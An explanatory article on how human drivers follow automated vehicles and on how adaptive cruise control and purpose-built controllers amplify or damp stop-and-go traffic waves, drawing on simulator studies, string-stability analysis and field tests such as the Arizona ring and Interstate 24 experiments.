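Differences in speed alone could make drivers appear to follow AVs more closely. Suppose drivers always leave a gap of 2 metres plus the distance they travel in 1.2 seconds, and cars are 4.6 metres long. The time headway is then 1.2 + 6.6/*v* seconds at a speed of *v* metres a second, which is 2.52 seconds at 18 km/h and 1.64 seconds at 54 km/h. If 60 per cent of the recordings behind AVs come from the higher speed, but only 43 per cent of those behind human drivers, the average headway is 0.15 seconds shorter behind AVs. That is as large as the difference in the Waymo recordings, even though drivers in this example follow both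 kinds of vehicle in the same way.

In *Beyond behavioural change*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024) examined such explanations using Lyft's recordings. They compared similar situations and ran simulations, and concluded that three factors contribute to the shorter headways: people followed AVs and human drivers in different conditions, AVs vary their driving less, and AVs' driving differs from that of humans in other ways. A simple comparison of averages therefore overstates how much drivers have changed their behaviour.

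Findings about one company's cars may also not apply to another's. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) found that Lyft's cars drove more conservatively than Waymo's at junctions without traffic lights and often provoked aggressive responses from human drivers, while Waymo's behaved more like people.

### Separating the label from the motion

To test whether people respond to the label, a researcher has to change how the car looks while keeping its motion the same. Testing the effect of motion requires changing how the car moves while keeping its appearance the same. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) reviews two small field tests that gave different answers. In one, Zhao and colleagues had ten people follow an AV. When the drivers could recognise it as an AV, those who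 believed in the technology followed more closely and the sceptics kept further back. When they couldn't, they followed it as they would any other car. This suggests that the drivers were responding to the label. It also suggests why an average can show no effect, since believers and sceptics may cancel each other out.

The other test, by Rahmati and colleagues, suggests that drivers respond to how an AV moves. Nine people followed a car that reproduced either an AV's speeds or a human driver's, with nothing to indicate which. They followed slightly more closely when the car reproduced the AV's speeds. A later analysis of the same data found that their speed also fluctuated about 19 per cent less and their acceleration 24 per cent less. The results of the two tests may differ by chance because each had so few drivers.

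Reddy and colleagues tried to separate the two in a driving simulator. Their 47 participants drove four times each, with cars that looked either automated or ordinary and drove in either an automated or a human style. In the automated style, cars obeyed the speed limit and kept constant headways. The human style had them speed slightly and vary their headways. The researchers then fitted a standard equation, the Intelligent Driver Model, to each drive. In this model, the gap that a driver wants is

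*s*\* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / 2√(*ab*)

Here *s*₀ is the gap at a standstill, *v* is the driver's speed and *T* is the time gap the driver wants. The last term widens the gap when the driver is closing on the car ahead at a speed Δ*v*, and it depends on the driver's maximum acceleration *a* and comfortable braking *b*. At a steady speed only the first two terms remain.

Drivers stopped about 1.5 metres closer to a car that looked automated. The effect on *T* was close to zero and not significant, and driving style had no clear effect on any of the parameters. The evidence for the difference in stopping distance (*s*₀) is also weak, because it only just reached significance in one of two versions of the model, and the researchers had tested five parameters. Participants also stopped more than 2 metres closer on their second drive than on their first, with practice, and those over 70 stopped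 about 4 metres further back than the youngest group.

The experiment also did not test how closely people follow a car while it is driving more smoothly. Participants encountered the two driving styles earlier in each drive, at motorway ramps and junctions. When the researchers measured following distance, the car ahead moved the same way in all four conditions. The experiment therefore shows only that a driving style seen earlier has little influence on how closely people follow.

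The evidence that the AV label itself affects how people drive is strongest for moving in ahead of an AV or stopping behind it. When people follow an AV at speed, its smoother motion and the traffic in which researchers record it explain at least part of the difference in their driving, and the label's effect seems to depend on what the driver thinks of the technology. None of these studies followed the same drivers for months, so it is unclear whether any of these habits grow or fade as people get used to AVs.

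### When the share of automated vehicles rises

Drivers may react differently to a single automated vehicle (AV) than to many. Saljoqi, Orsini and Rossi (2026) put 160 people in a simulator and raised the AV share on a highway from 0 to 75 per cent. The AVs varied in whether they drove cautiously or aggressively and whether they were recognisable as AVs. The table shows how much the average time headway fell compared with traffic without AVs.

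| AV share | Aggressive AVs | Cautious AVs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.1% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| 75% | 13.2% | 17.3% |

Much of the change appeared at a 25 per cent AV share, and with aggressive AVs it hardly grew after that. Participants also matched the speed of the car ahead 4.5 to 6.2 per cent more steadily, regardless of the AVs' appearance or driving style. At the two higher shares, the reductions were larger with cautious AVs than with aggressive ones. Simple imitation doesn't explain this, because copying cautious AVs should have made participants hang back.

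Other simulator studies give conflicting results on whether drivers copy AVs. Reddy and colleagues describe one by de Zwart and colleagues in which the AVs looked like any other car but followed closely and reacted fast. Median headway fell from 2.09 seconds with no AVs to 1.70 at a 50 per cent AV share and 1.35 at 100 per cent, which looks like copying. In Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi (2022), *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, the AVs were also unmarked but kept longer gaps than human drivers. Average headways rose from 3 to 3.5 seconds on the open highway but fell from 2.3 to 1.3 near on-ramps, where traffic was denser. More than 90 per cent of participants changed their driving significantly, but not all in the same way.

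A rising share of automated vehicles also changes which vehicles people follow, and this alone can shift the average. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 63 people drive in virtual reality while the share of automated trucks went from 20 to 80 per cent. The share of following time they spent at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5 to 18.1 per cent. The change in which vehicles they followed could produce such a fall even if people had not become more careful around automation.

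The participants did not change how they followed either kind of vehicle. They kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars at every share of trucks, and the time they spent behind trucks rose from 8 to 48 per cent. If drivers kept a gap below 1.5 seconds for 31 per cent of the time they were behind cars and 5 per cent of the time they were behind trucks, the change in the mix would produce both totals almost exactly. The trucks differed from the cars in both size and automation, so the experiment can't show which made people keep back. The participants were recruited by emails to university students and were all 45 or younger, and people tend to underestimate distances in virtual-reality headsets.

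### What a simulation leaves out

No road has traffic that is 50 per cent AVs, so engineers have to simulate how much traffic such a road would carry. Reddy and colleagues found only two simulation studies in which human drivers behaved differently behind AVs, and in both they kept further back. One used a gap of 2.4 seconds behind AVs and 1.8 seconds behind human drivers, and the other added up to 10 metres behind AVs. Neither study had measurements to support the change, and most measurements since then suggest that people follow AVs more closely than they follow human drivers.

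How people drive around AVs can matter as much as the AVs' own settings. An example is the earlier lane, where people keep a headway of 1.5 seconds and careful AVs keep 2.5, but now with AVs making up half the vehicles, in random order.

| How people react to AVs | Vehicles an hour |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 1,800 |
| Everyone follows 16.6% more closely, as in the simulator with cautious AVs | 1,920 |
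| People keep a third further back behind AVs, as one simulation assumed | 1,690 |

If these reactions carry over to real roads, a model that holds human behaviour fixed is therefore off by about 6 per cent in either direction. It will also miss some of the danger, because two cars can follow closely behind a smoothly driven car without trouble until it brakes for something that the driver behind hasn't seen. Rear-end collisions of this kind are already common among crashes involving AVs. Shorter headways also affect how stop-and-go waves grow.

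Researchers who add a reaction to the model must decide what people react to. If people react to the vehicle ahead, the simulation needs separate settings for following a person and following an AV, as in the model by Lyu and colleagues. If people change how they drive in all traffic once AVs become common, the settings must vary with the AV share. Lyu and colleagues warn that when researchers take the values for people from one road and those for AVs from another, part of the simulated difference between them may come from differences between the roads.

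The differences between individual drivers are far larger than most of these effects. In the experiment with automated trucks, they accounted for 52 to 77 per cent of the variation in the main results. A simulation in which every human driver makes the same average adjustment would leave out both the sceptics who drop back and the enthusiasts who follow more closely, who affect the cars behind them quite differently.

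## How traffic waves grow when automated vehicles join

Stop-and-go waves, the slow bands that travel backwards through traffic, often have no visible cause. In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues showed that ordinary drivers can create one on a road with no junctions, hills or obstacles. In their experiment, which the Institute of Physics described in *An accident?* (2008), they put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h. At first the cars flowed freely. Then small changes in speed spread around the ring, and some cars came to a brief standstill.

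A traffic wave grows because drivers react late. When a car slows by 1 km/h, the driver behind notices a moment later. By then the gap has shrunk, and the driver has to go slower than the car ahead for a while to restore it. Each following driver slows a little more, until someone further back has to stop. The jam then persists because cars join it at the back as others leave at the front. If each stationary car takes up 7 metres and one pulls away every 1.25 seconds, the front of the jam moves backwards at 5.6 metres a second, or about 20 km/h.

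In a follow-up by the same group, *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) measured about that speed on a 314-metre circle inside a baseball stadium. With 25 cars the traffic flowed smoothly, with 32 or 34 it jammed, and with 28 to 30 it could do either. The tipping point was therefore between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre. On a Japanese expressway it is about 25 per kilometre, but cars there travel three times as fast and need about three times as much room. The results also depended on how people drove. On the first of the two days, they drove so cautiously that speeds did not become more uneven as cars were added, even with 40 on the circle.

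An AV that joins such a stream replaces one of the drivers who pass the disturbance on. The wave then shrinks or grows depending on how the AV responds to the car ahead.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

A car-following model is a formula for a car's acceleration, given its own speed and what the car ahead is doing. One of the most widely used is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce jams on German freeways. It gives the acceleration as

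*a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)ᵟ − (*s*\*/*s*)²], where *s*\* = *s*₀ + *vT* − *v*Δ*v* / 2√(*ab*)

The values in the table are invented but plausible.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | The car's speed | 10 m/s |
| *v*₀ | Speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 30 m/s |
| *δ* | How sharply acceleration fades as *v* nears *v*₀ | 4 |
| *s* | Gap to the car ahead, bumper to bumper | varies |
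| *s*\* | Gap the driver wants at this moment | varies |
| *s*₀ | Gap at a standstill | 2 m |
| *T* | Time gap the driver wants | 1.5 s |
| Δ*v* | Leader's speed minus the car's own | 0 in steady traffic |
| *a* | Maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| *b* | Comfortable braking | 2 m/s² |

(The version of *s*\* given earlier, for the simulator study, measured Δ*v* the other way round, so its last term had a plus sign.)

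The first two terms in the square brackets make the car accelerate towards the speed its driver wants. The third makes it brake when the gap is shorter than the driver wants. In steady traffic the terms balance when the gap is (*s*₀ + *vT*)/√(1 − (*v*/*v*₀)ᵟ), which is 17.1 metres with the example values. Treiber and colleagues reproduced, in outline, all the kinds of jam they had seen in detector data by changing only *T* along the road to represent bottlenecks.

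### When a disturbance grows from car to car

Traffic is string stable if a speed disturbance shrinks, or at least does not grow, as it passes from car to car. A simple test for this works for any formula *f*(*s*, *v*, Δ*v*) that gives a car's acceleration from its gap *s* to the leader, its speed *v* and the leader's speed minus its own, Δ*v*. Let f_s, f_v and f_Δv be the changes in acceleration per unit change in each of these, with the other two held fixed. Normally f_s and f_Δv are positive, because a driver speeds up when the gap widens or the leader pulls away, and f_v is negative.

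Start from steady traffic and disturb it slightly. Let *w* be the small change in the leader's speed, *u* the change in the follower's speed and *g* the change in the gap. Then

d*u*/d*t* = f_s *g* + f_v *u* + f_Δv (*w* − *u*)

d*g*/d*t* = *w* − *u*

Any small disturbance is a sum of regular swings, so it is enough to consider a leader whose speed swings at a single frequency *ω*. If complex numbers represent the swings, taking a rate of change amounts to multiplying by i*ω*. The second equation then gives *g* = (*w* − *u*)/i*ω*, and substituting this in the first gives

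*u*/*w* = (f_s + i*ω* f_Δv) / (f_s − *ω*² + i*ω* (f_Δv − f_v))

The size of this ratio is the gain, or how many times larger the follower's swing is than the leader's. It is at most 1 when the bottom of the fraction is at least as large as the top. Squaring both sizes and cancelling what they have in common leaves

*ω*² (*ω*² + f_v² − 2·f_v·f_Δv − 2·f_s) ≥ 0

This has to hold at every frequency, including very slow swings for which the *ω*² inside the brackets is close to zero. No disturbance grows, therefore, if

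f_v² − 2·f_v·f_Δv − 2·f_s ≥ 0

Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, state the same condition in a different notation.

Because f_v is negative, the middle term is positive, and only the last term counts against stability. Reacting strongly to the gap amplifies a wave, while reacting strongly to the speed difference damps it, because the speed difference changes before the gap does. The step before the final condition also shows that if the condition fails, slow swings grow while sufficiently fast ones still die out.

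The optimal velocity model is a useful check. It gives each gap a suitable speed *V*(*s*), and the driver accelerates at *α*[*V*(*s*) − *v*], where *α* is how quickly the driver corrects. Here f_s is *αV*′(*s*), f_v is −*α* and f_Δv is zero, so the condition becomes *α*² − 2*αV*′(*s*) ≥ 0, or *V*′(*s*) ≤ *α*/2. A driver who keeps a time gap of *T* seconds has *V*′(*s*) = 1/*T*, so the adaptation time 1/*α* must be at most half the time gap, or 0.75 seconds for a gap of 1.5 seconds. Treiber and colleagues put realistic adaptation times at about 10 seconds in cities and 40 on freeways. A driver who watched only the gap would therefore set off waves almost all the time. People do better because they also notice when the car ahead is going slower than they are.

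In the Intelligent Driver Model, the example driver also fails the test at 10 m/s.

| Driver | Left side of the condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Example values | −0.052 | Disturbances grow |
| Time gap 2.5 s instead of 1.5 s | −0.013 | Disturbances grow |
| Maximum acceleration 2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² | +0.083 | Disturbances shrink |

A longer gap between cars helps keep traffic waves from growing, but a brisker response helps more. This creates a trade-off for makers of automated cars, because passengers tend to prefer a gentle ride.

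A gain only slightly above 1 is enough to cause trouble, because gains multiply from car to car. If every car enlarges a swing by 1.26 per cent, the swing is 1.0126¹⁰⁰, or about 3.5, times as large after 100 cars. A dip of 2 km/h grows to 7 km/h, and after another 100 cars to 24 km/h. If every car instead reduced the swing by 1.26 per cent, less than a third of it would remain after 100 cars. Nobody sitting in one of these cars could tell whether it was enlarging or reducing the swing. The example driver's gain peaks at about 1.02, for swings that take about 40 seconds, and over 100 cars this multiplies to a factor of about 7.

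### Field tests of adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control is the most common form of automation on the road. Carmakers don't publish its formulas, so researchers have to infer them from how the cars move. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, did this for seven models from the 2018 model year. They recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving behind a car that followed set speeds, then fitted the formula

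acceleration = *k*₁(*s* − *η* − *hv*) + *k*₂Δ*v*

where *η* is the standstill gap, *h* is the time gap, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the strengths of the reactions to the gap and to the speed difference. The fitted version also had a sensor delay of up to a second.

All seven car models failed the test for string stability at both their shortest and their longest distance settings. If we ignore the delay, which makes the test harder to pass, the condition is *k*₁*h*² + 2*k*₂*h* ≥ 2. With the fitted values, the left side ranges from only 0.30 to 0.89. For the full-size saloon on its longest setting, the value is 0.74, and the car would have to react almost three times as strongly to speed differences to reach 2.

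Gunter and colleagues then lined up seven of these saloons on their shortest setting behind a lead car travelling at 80 km/h. When the lead car slowed by about 10 km/h, each car behind braked harder than the one in front of it. The last had slowed by 40 km/h when its cruise control switched off and the driver took over. The drop in speed grew by an average of 23 per cent per car. The fitted formula had predicted that the last car would slow by only 34 km/h.

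Other tests had similar results. In December 2019 a team from the Czech Technical University invited owners of cars with adaptive cruise control to drive in line on a two-kilometre airport taxiway. AA4CC (2019), the team's own report, describes the line as string unstable. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) analysed five commercial cars on a Swedish test track and ten on a Hungarian one and also found that they amplified disturbances. Based on the Hungarian test, *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, by Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, proposes requirements for future systems. According to the review by Korbmacher and colleagues, Knoop and colleagues drove seven Level 2 cars in line for almost 500 kilometres on public roads. Lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable to keep together safely, and other drivers kept cutting in.

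A system that fails the test can still damp some disturbances, as the derivation suggests. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) found that a 2015 luxury electric car's cruise control was string unstable, but that some disturbances still shrank in simulated lines of moderate length.

### Are people any better?

People also produce waves, as the ring experiments showed, so a system that amplifies disturbances could still be an improvement on human drivers. Gunter and colleagues make this point, but they did not test human drivers. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* includes a comparison from the Swedish track, where 87.5 per cent of the estimated gains from one car to the next were below 1 when people drove manually. This result favours the human drivers, but it comes from one track with a few cars,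 and the ring experiments show that it may not hold in dense traffic.

*From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (Zhao and Yu, 2025) offers a possible reason for the difference. It fits one formula to recordings of 40 people driving on an 800-metre ring and of cars using adaptive cruise control in ordinary traffic. Most of the human drivers reacted more strongly to speed differences than most of the automated cars did, and this reaction damps waves. Some automated cars also kept a standstill gap of 15 to 20 metres, compared with less than 5 for most people. But the fitted values could differ more between two automated cars, or between two people, than between the averages for the two groups.

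This formula predicts that many of the human drivers would damp every disturbance, so it can't fully explain human driving. It leaves out reaction time and lapses of attention, both of which can start or feed a wave. Automated cars have delays too. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a study that found cruise control's reaction times comparable to people's, and a later test by the same researchers that measured 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. They attribute the slow response to manufacturers' preference for comfort and smooth driving.

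### Four kinds of leader and follower

Tests of identical cars in a line provide little information about traffic in which people and AVs follow one another in every combination. Lyu and colleagues ran simulations based on recordings of all four pairings. They cut the recordings into about 10.7 million overlapping four-second clips and fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to each. The AVs ranged from commercial cars with adaptive cruise control to test vehicles from companies such as Waymo, so the results cover a mixture of automation levels. The table gives averages over all speeds.

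| Follower | Leader | Standstill gap *s*₀ | Time gap *T* | Maximum acceleration *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 2.4 m | 1.35 s | 0.82 m/s² |
| Person | AV | 0.4 m | 1.01 s | 1.43 m/s² |
| AV | Person | 2.4 m | 1.99 s | 0.58 m/s² |
| AV | AV | 4.9 m | 1.43 s | 0.38 m/s² |

The AVs accelerate gently, which weakens damping in this model. The second row is consistent with the earlier evidence that people follow AVs closely. It may also reflect where the driving was recorded, since the average desired speed in that row is 49 km/h, which is typical of city streets.

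Lyu and colleagues then trained a neural network to produce realistic sets of these values for a given pairing and traffic state. This let them simulate mixtures that don't yet exist on any road, such as traffic with 80 per cent AVs. They generated 100 random lines of 100 vehicles for each mixture and calculated how much a disturbance could grow between the first vehicle and the last.

| Speed | AVs' time headways compared with people's | Amplification over 100 vehicles | Shortest swing that typically grows |
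|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | Longer | Up to about 3.5 | About 1 minute |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | Shorter | Up to about 1.4 | About 10 minutes |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | Shorter | Below about 1.05 | About 26 minutes |

The amplification figures are for the worst-performing mixtures, and 95 per cent of the random lines stayed below them. Each vehicle contributed very little. Even at 10 m/s, nine out of ten vehicles had a gain below about 1.07, and well over half of both the human and the automated followers amplified some disturbance. At 20 and 30 m/s, amplification was more common among AVs than among human drivers. Lyu and colleagues checked the calculations by simulating a lead car whose speed swung by 5 per cent. The swing grew along the line in all three mixtures they tried at 10 m/s, but shrank in all three at 20 and 30 m/s, though least in the mixture with the most AVs.

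### Capacity before and after a jam forms

Because of this reversal in headways, the effect of AVs on how much traffic a lane can carry depends on speed. A higher AV share increases it at 20 and 30 m/s, where AVs keep shorter headways than people, but reduces it at 10 m/s, where they keep longer ones. Earlier road studies of adaptive cruise control are consistent with the result at 10 m/s. In one that Korbmacher and colleagues cite, four car models using the system kept longer headways than human drivers in saturated traffic.

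In Lyu and colleagues' ring-road simulations, the lane's peak flow rose with the AV share when the vehicles used driving behaviour recorded at 20 or 30 m/s. But once the ring was too full for free flow, all-AV traffic had the lowest flow, whatever speed the behaviour was recorded at. The averages in the first table give a rough idea of why. At 3 m/s, people following people would leave about 6.5 metres between bumpers, and AVs following AVs would leave about 9.2. With cars 4.6 metres long, the lane would carry about 980 human-driven cars an hour or 780 automated ones.

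The drop after the peak was also steeper in mixtures with many AVs. Bands of slow traffic filled part of the ring and kept moving backwards. In three sample simulations, these bands became longer and better defined as the share of AVs rose.

### AVs in clusters

The same number of AVs can have different effects depending on whether they are scattered among human drivers or bunched together. Lyu and colleagues describe this with a clustering number *O* between −1 and 1. If *P* is the AV share, the probability that the vehicle behind an AV is another AV is

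*P* + *O*(1 − *P*)

When half the vehicles are automated and *O* is zero, the order is random and the average run of AVs is two vehicles long. If *O* is 0.6, the average run is five.

Clustering changes capacity because it changes how often each pairing occurs. Suppose that at low speed people keep a headway of 2.0 seconds behind people and 1.9 behind AVs, while AVs keep 2.8 seconds behind people and 2.4 behind each other. These values are invented, but their order matches what Lyu and colleagues found for AVs. A lane with only human drivers carries 1,800 vehicles an hour, and a lane with only AVs carries 1,500. In a random half-and-half mixture, all four pairings are equally common and the lane carries about 1,580. If *O* is 0.6, fewer AVs follow people and the lane carries about 1,610. In the simulations, clustering generally increased capacity at higher speeds as well.

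Clustering also strengthened amplification, which was greatest where AVs were both numerous and bunched. Lyu and colleagues explain that similar vehicles in a row amplify the same slow swings, whereas alternating types partly interrupt them. But their calculation multiplies the gains of all the vehicles, and the order in which the gains are multiplied doesn't affect the result. Clustering can therefore affect the result only by changing which pairings occur and how much the lines differ from one another. With an AV share of 80 per cent and *O* at 0.6, the number of AVs in a random line of 100 varies about twice as much as without clustering. Some lines therefore have unusually many AVs, which alone would raise a figure that describes the worst lines.

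The result still matters in practice for proposals to give AVs their own lane, where they would follow only other AVs. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the capacity benefit of such a lane depends on whether AVs are string stable at the lane's operating speeds.

### How far the simulated figures can be trusted

Lyu and colleagues warn that their recordings come from different kinds of road. Much of the data on fast AVs was collected on highways, so the shorter headways at 20 and 30 m/s may be partly due to highway driving rather than automation. The human data also mixes road types. For people following people, the fitted braking values fall into two clusters, a low one from a highway data set and a high one from Lyft's city and suburban recordings. Another reason to be careful with the high-speed headways is the Federal Highway Administration's estimate, mentioned earlier, that AVs keep slightly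 longer time gaps than small human-driven vehicles.

The simulations show much less amplification than the field tests. At 72 km/h, a simulated disturbance grows by a factor of 1.4 over 100 vehicles, or about a third of one per cent per vehicle. Gunter and colleagues measured growth of 23 per cent per car at 80 km/h. Their test used identical cars on the shortest setting, which is close to a worst case, while the simulations mix many systems and settings. But the simulations may also understate the growth, because the model has no reaction delay and a four-second clip shows only a small part of a swing that lasts a minute or more. Lyu and colleagues themselves recommend long observations and long lines of cars for detecting slow disturbances.

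The simulated waves travelled backwards at 7 to 15 km/h, whereas real ones travel at about 15 to 20 km/h. The simulations had only one lane with no merging, and each vehicle kept the same fitted values even when traffic slowed from free flow to a crawl. The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than their size. The finding about amplification at low speed has the best support, because Lyu and colleagues cite observations of human traffic and tests of commercial cruise control that agree with it.

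### Why earlier studies promised smoother traffic

For decades, simulations suggested that a modest number of automated cars would relieve congestion. Korbmacher and colleagues list several of these simulations. One from the early 1990s estimated that traffic flow would improve by 13 per cent if 40 per cent of vehicles had adaptive cruise control with a time gap of 1 second. Two others found that a share of 20 per cent could remove jams almost completely.

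These results depended on what the researchers assumed about the cars. In the lane described earlier, where people keep a headway of 1.5 seconds at 108 km/h, a car with a time gap of 1 second has a headway of about 1.15 seconds. If 40 per cent of cars are like this, the lane carries 10 per cent more traffic, purely because they follow more closely. Commercial systems offer time gaps from roughly 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, and a driver who selects a long one gives up this gain. Similarly, an automated car simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model, which some of the optimistic studies used, can damp waves or amplify them, depending on the value chosen for its acceleration.

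Lyu and colleagues make a similar distinction. Studies that report gains have often assumed connected vehicles, short headways within groups of AVs, or controllers designed to stabilise traffic. In *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) put controllers of this last kind in 100 cars on a Tennessee highway. Studies of the cars people can buy have found cautious headways, delayed responses and growing disturbances.

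Connecting cars by radio does seem to keep traffic waves from growing. In a test that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, the same four cars amplified disturbances with ordinary adaptive cruise control and damped them when they could also exchange data. Simulations by Gong and colleagues suggest that a link to the car directly ahead provides much of the benefit. However, few cars on the road have such a link, and it does nothing when the car ahead lacks one.

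Better control of a single car may be easier to introduce. *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2022) proposes using the car's radar to track two vehicles ahead instead of one, which gives earlier warning of a slowdown without radio communication. Donà, Mattas and colleagues found this was enough for string stability in a wide range of scenarios. Lyu and colleagues also favour improving how AVs respond to the speed of the vehicle ahead over making them keep further back. Longer headways would reduce capacity at every speed, and AVs already keep the longest ones in slow traffic, where the waves grow most.

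## Calming traffic waves with a few controlled vehicles

Commercial cruise control tends to enlarge traffic waves, but engineers can program a car to shrink them. Suppose that 95 of every 100 cars have human drivers who each enlarge a swing in speed by 1.26 per cent, as in the earlier example. Together they make the swing about 3.3 times as large (1.0126⁹⁵). To cancel that growth, each of the other five cars must cut the swing to about 79 per cent of its size, because 0.79⁵ is roughly 1/3.3. With only one such car in 100, that car must cut the swing to 29 per cent.

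A controlled car damps a wave by letting the gap ahead of it grow and shrink. Suppose the car ahead alternates between 30 seconds at 15 metres a second and 30 seconds at 5. A follower that holds a steady 10 metres a second falls back by 150 metres in the fast half and makes up the distance in the slow half, and the drivers behind it never notice the wave. Cutting the swing to 80 per cent of its original size, so that the follower alternates between 14 and 6 metres a second, requires the gap to grow by only 30 metres. Cutting it to 29 per cent requires about 107 metres. When there are fewer controlled cars, each must cut the swing more, which requires a longer gap.

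The hard part is choosing the speed. In this example, a controlled car that holds 11 metres a second gains on the traffic ahead until it has to brake, which starts a new wave. If it holds 9, it falls steadily further back and delays everyone behind it. The car therefore needs a good estimate of the average speed of traffic it has not yet reached.

### The Arizona ring experiment

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the Japanese ring experiment with one car under their control. They used a circle 260 metres around, with 21 cars in the first two runs and 22 in the third. They told the human drivers to drive as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose. A wave appeared within three minutes in every run. The researchers let it continue for at least 45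 seconds, then began controlling the speed of one car while a person steered it.

Each run used a different method. In the first, a program called FollowerStopper held a speed that the researchers chose, unless the car ahead was too close. If the gap was steady, the program slowed the car when the gap was below 6 metres and stopped it below 4.5 metres. If the gap was shrinking by 3 metres a second, these limits rose to 15 and 7.5 metres.

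In the second run, a trained driver tried to hold 14 and later 16 miles an hour without automation, following instructions from an observer who tracked the average speed. In the third run, software calculated the target speed from the car's average over the previous 38 seconds, or about one lap, and added as much as 1 metre a second when the gap ahead was long.

The table compares the best controlled period of each run with the period just after the wave appeared. Speed variation is the standard deviation of speed across all the cars.

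| | FollowerStopper | Trained driver | Software using its own average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed variation | −80.8% | −49.5% | −54.7% |
| Fuel per kilometre | −42.5% | −22.1% | −28.1% |
| Hard braking | −98.6% | −76.2% | −74.4% |
| Throughput | +14.1% | +9.8% | −2.5% |

The best figures from the first run overstate the overall effect because they come from only one of five controlled periods. The researchers tried target speeds of 6.5, 7, 7.5 and 8 metres a second, then 7.5 again, and the best figures are from the first spell at 7.5. In the second spell at that speed, fuel use was only 32 per cent below its level in the wave. Over all five periods, fuel use was about a third lower and throughput was about 5 per cent higher. At 8 metres a second, the car was faster than the average traffic and the wave came back.

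The third run is closest to what a car could do without outside help, but it did not restore the flow lost to the wave. The ring carried 2,160 vehicles an hour before the wave, 1,755 during it and 1,711 with the controller on. The second run suggests that automation isn't essential, since a person who knew the right speed cut fuel use by more than a fifth.

### One car and one wave on Interstate 24

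In November 2022 some of the same researchers tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, where 276 cameras on tall poles record every vehicle along 4.2 miles of road. They were part of CIRCLES, a consortium of universities that worked with several carmakers. Most of the test involved a fleet of 100 cars, but *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) analysed a single Toyota in that fleet as it met one wave in the morning rush hour.

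The Toyota's software repeatedly computed three accelerations and used the lowest. The first kept the car slow enough to stop safely even if its leader braked as hard as possible. This is close to the worst-case rule described earlier, but it solves for speed instead of distance and leaves out reaction time. The second moved the car's speed towards a target, which came either from a central server or from the leader's average speed over roughly the length of one wave. When the leader slowed, the third applied the gentlest braking that would still keep a safe distance if the leader went on slowing to a stop.

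The radar sometimes failed to detect the car ahead, for example on a curve. If the software had kept using that car's last measured speed, the controlled car could have driven too slowly, fallen out of radar range and stayed there. The software instead gradually increased its estimate of the gap, so that the controlled car sped up until the radar detected the car ahead again.

Hayat and colleagues compared the variance of speeds behind the Toyota with the variance in the 1,400 metres ahead of it, in the same lane.

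| Traffic included behind the car | Change in speed variance |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 400 m | −52% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 800 m | −41% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,200 m | −11% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so these figures look larger than they would as standard deviations, the measure used in Arizona. Within 400 metres, the variance fell from 19.6 to 9.4, so the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 3.1 metres a second, or by about 31 per cent. This is a smaller reduction than in any of the three ring runs.

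Swings in speed reappeared about 600 metres behind the Toyota. Variance over the whole 1,400 metres behind it was 5 per cent higher than ahead, so speeds in the more distant part must have varied considerably more than they did in front. One run can't show whether human drivers rebuilt the same wave or produced a new one.

The comparison also assumes that, without the controlled car, the traffic behind it would have looked like the traffic ahead. The wave passed through the whole stretch in another lane that had no controlled car, which supports this assumption. But the result comes from a single wave, and the software controlled the car only part of the time. It could engage only above 20 miles an hour, and it could switch off if another car cut in closely or braked hard ahead. In slow traffic, the driver followed the software's commands by hand, with help from a researcher in the passenger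 seat.

### Learning to smooth traffic

Stern's and Hayat's controllers are formulas that engineers wrote by hand. Researchers have also trained controllers with reinforcement learning, and much of this work began with Flow, a program from the University of California, Berkeley, that connects traffic simulators to learning software. According to Lee and colleagues, Flow's developers used it to train a controller that reproduced the Arizona result, then extended the method to simulated motorways and city streets.

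*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes a simulation of a stretch of Interstate 210 in California in which one car in ten was automated. Each automated car received only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and was rewarded for using little fuel. Average fuel use across all vehicles fell by 25 per cent, and the flow of traffic did not decrease.

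The policy had trained with traffic leaving the stretch at 5 metres a second. When the researchers changed that speed, the policy did about as well as FollowerStopper, even though they gave only FollowerStopper the correct speed each time. Learning solved the problem of choosing a target speed, at least in this simulation.

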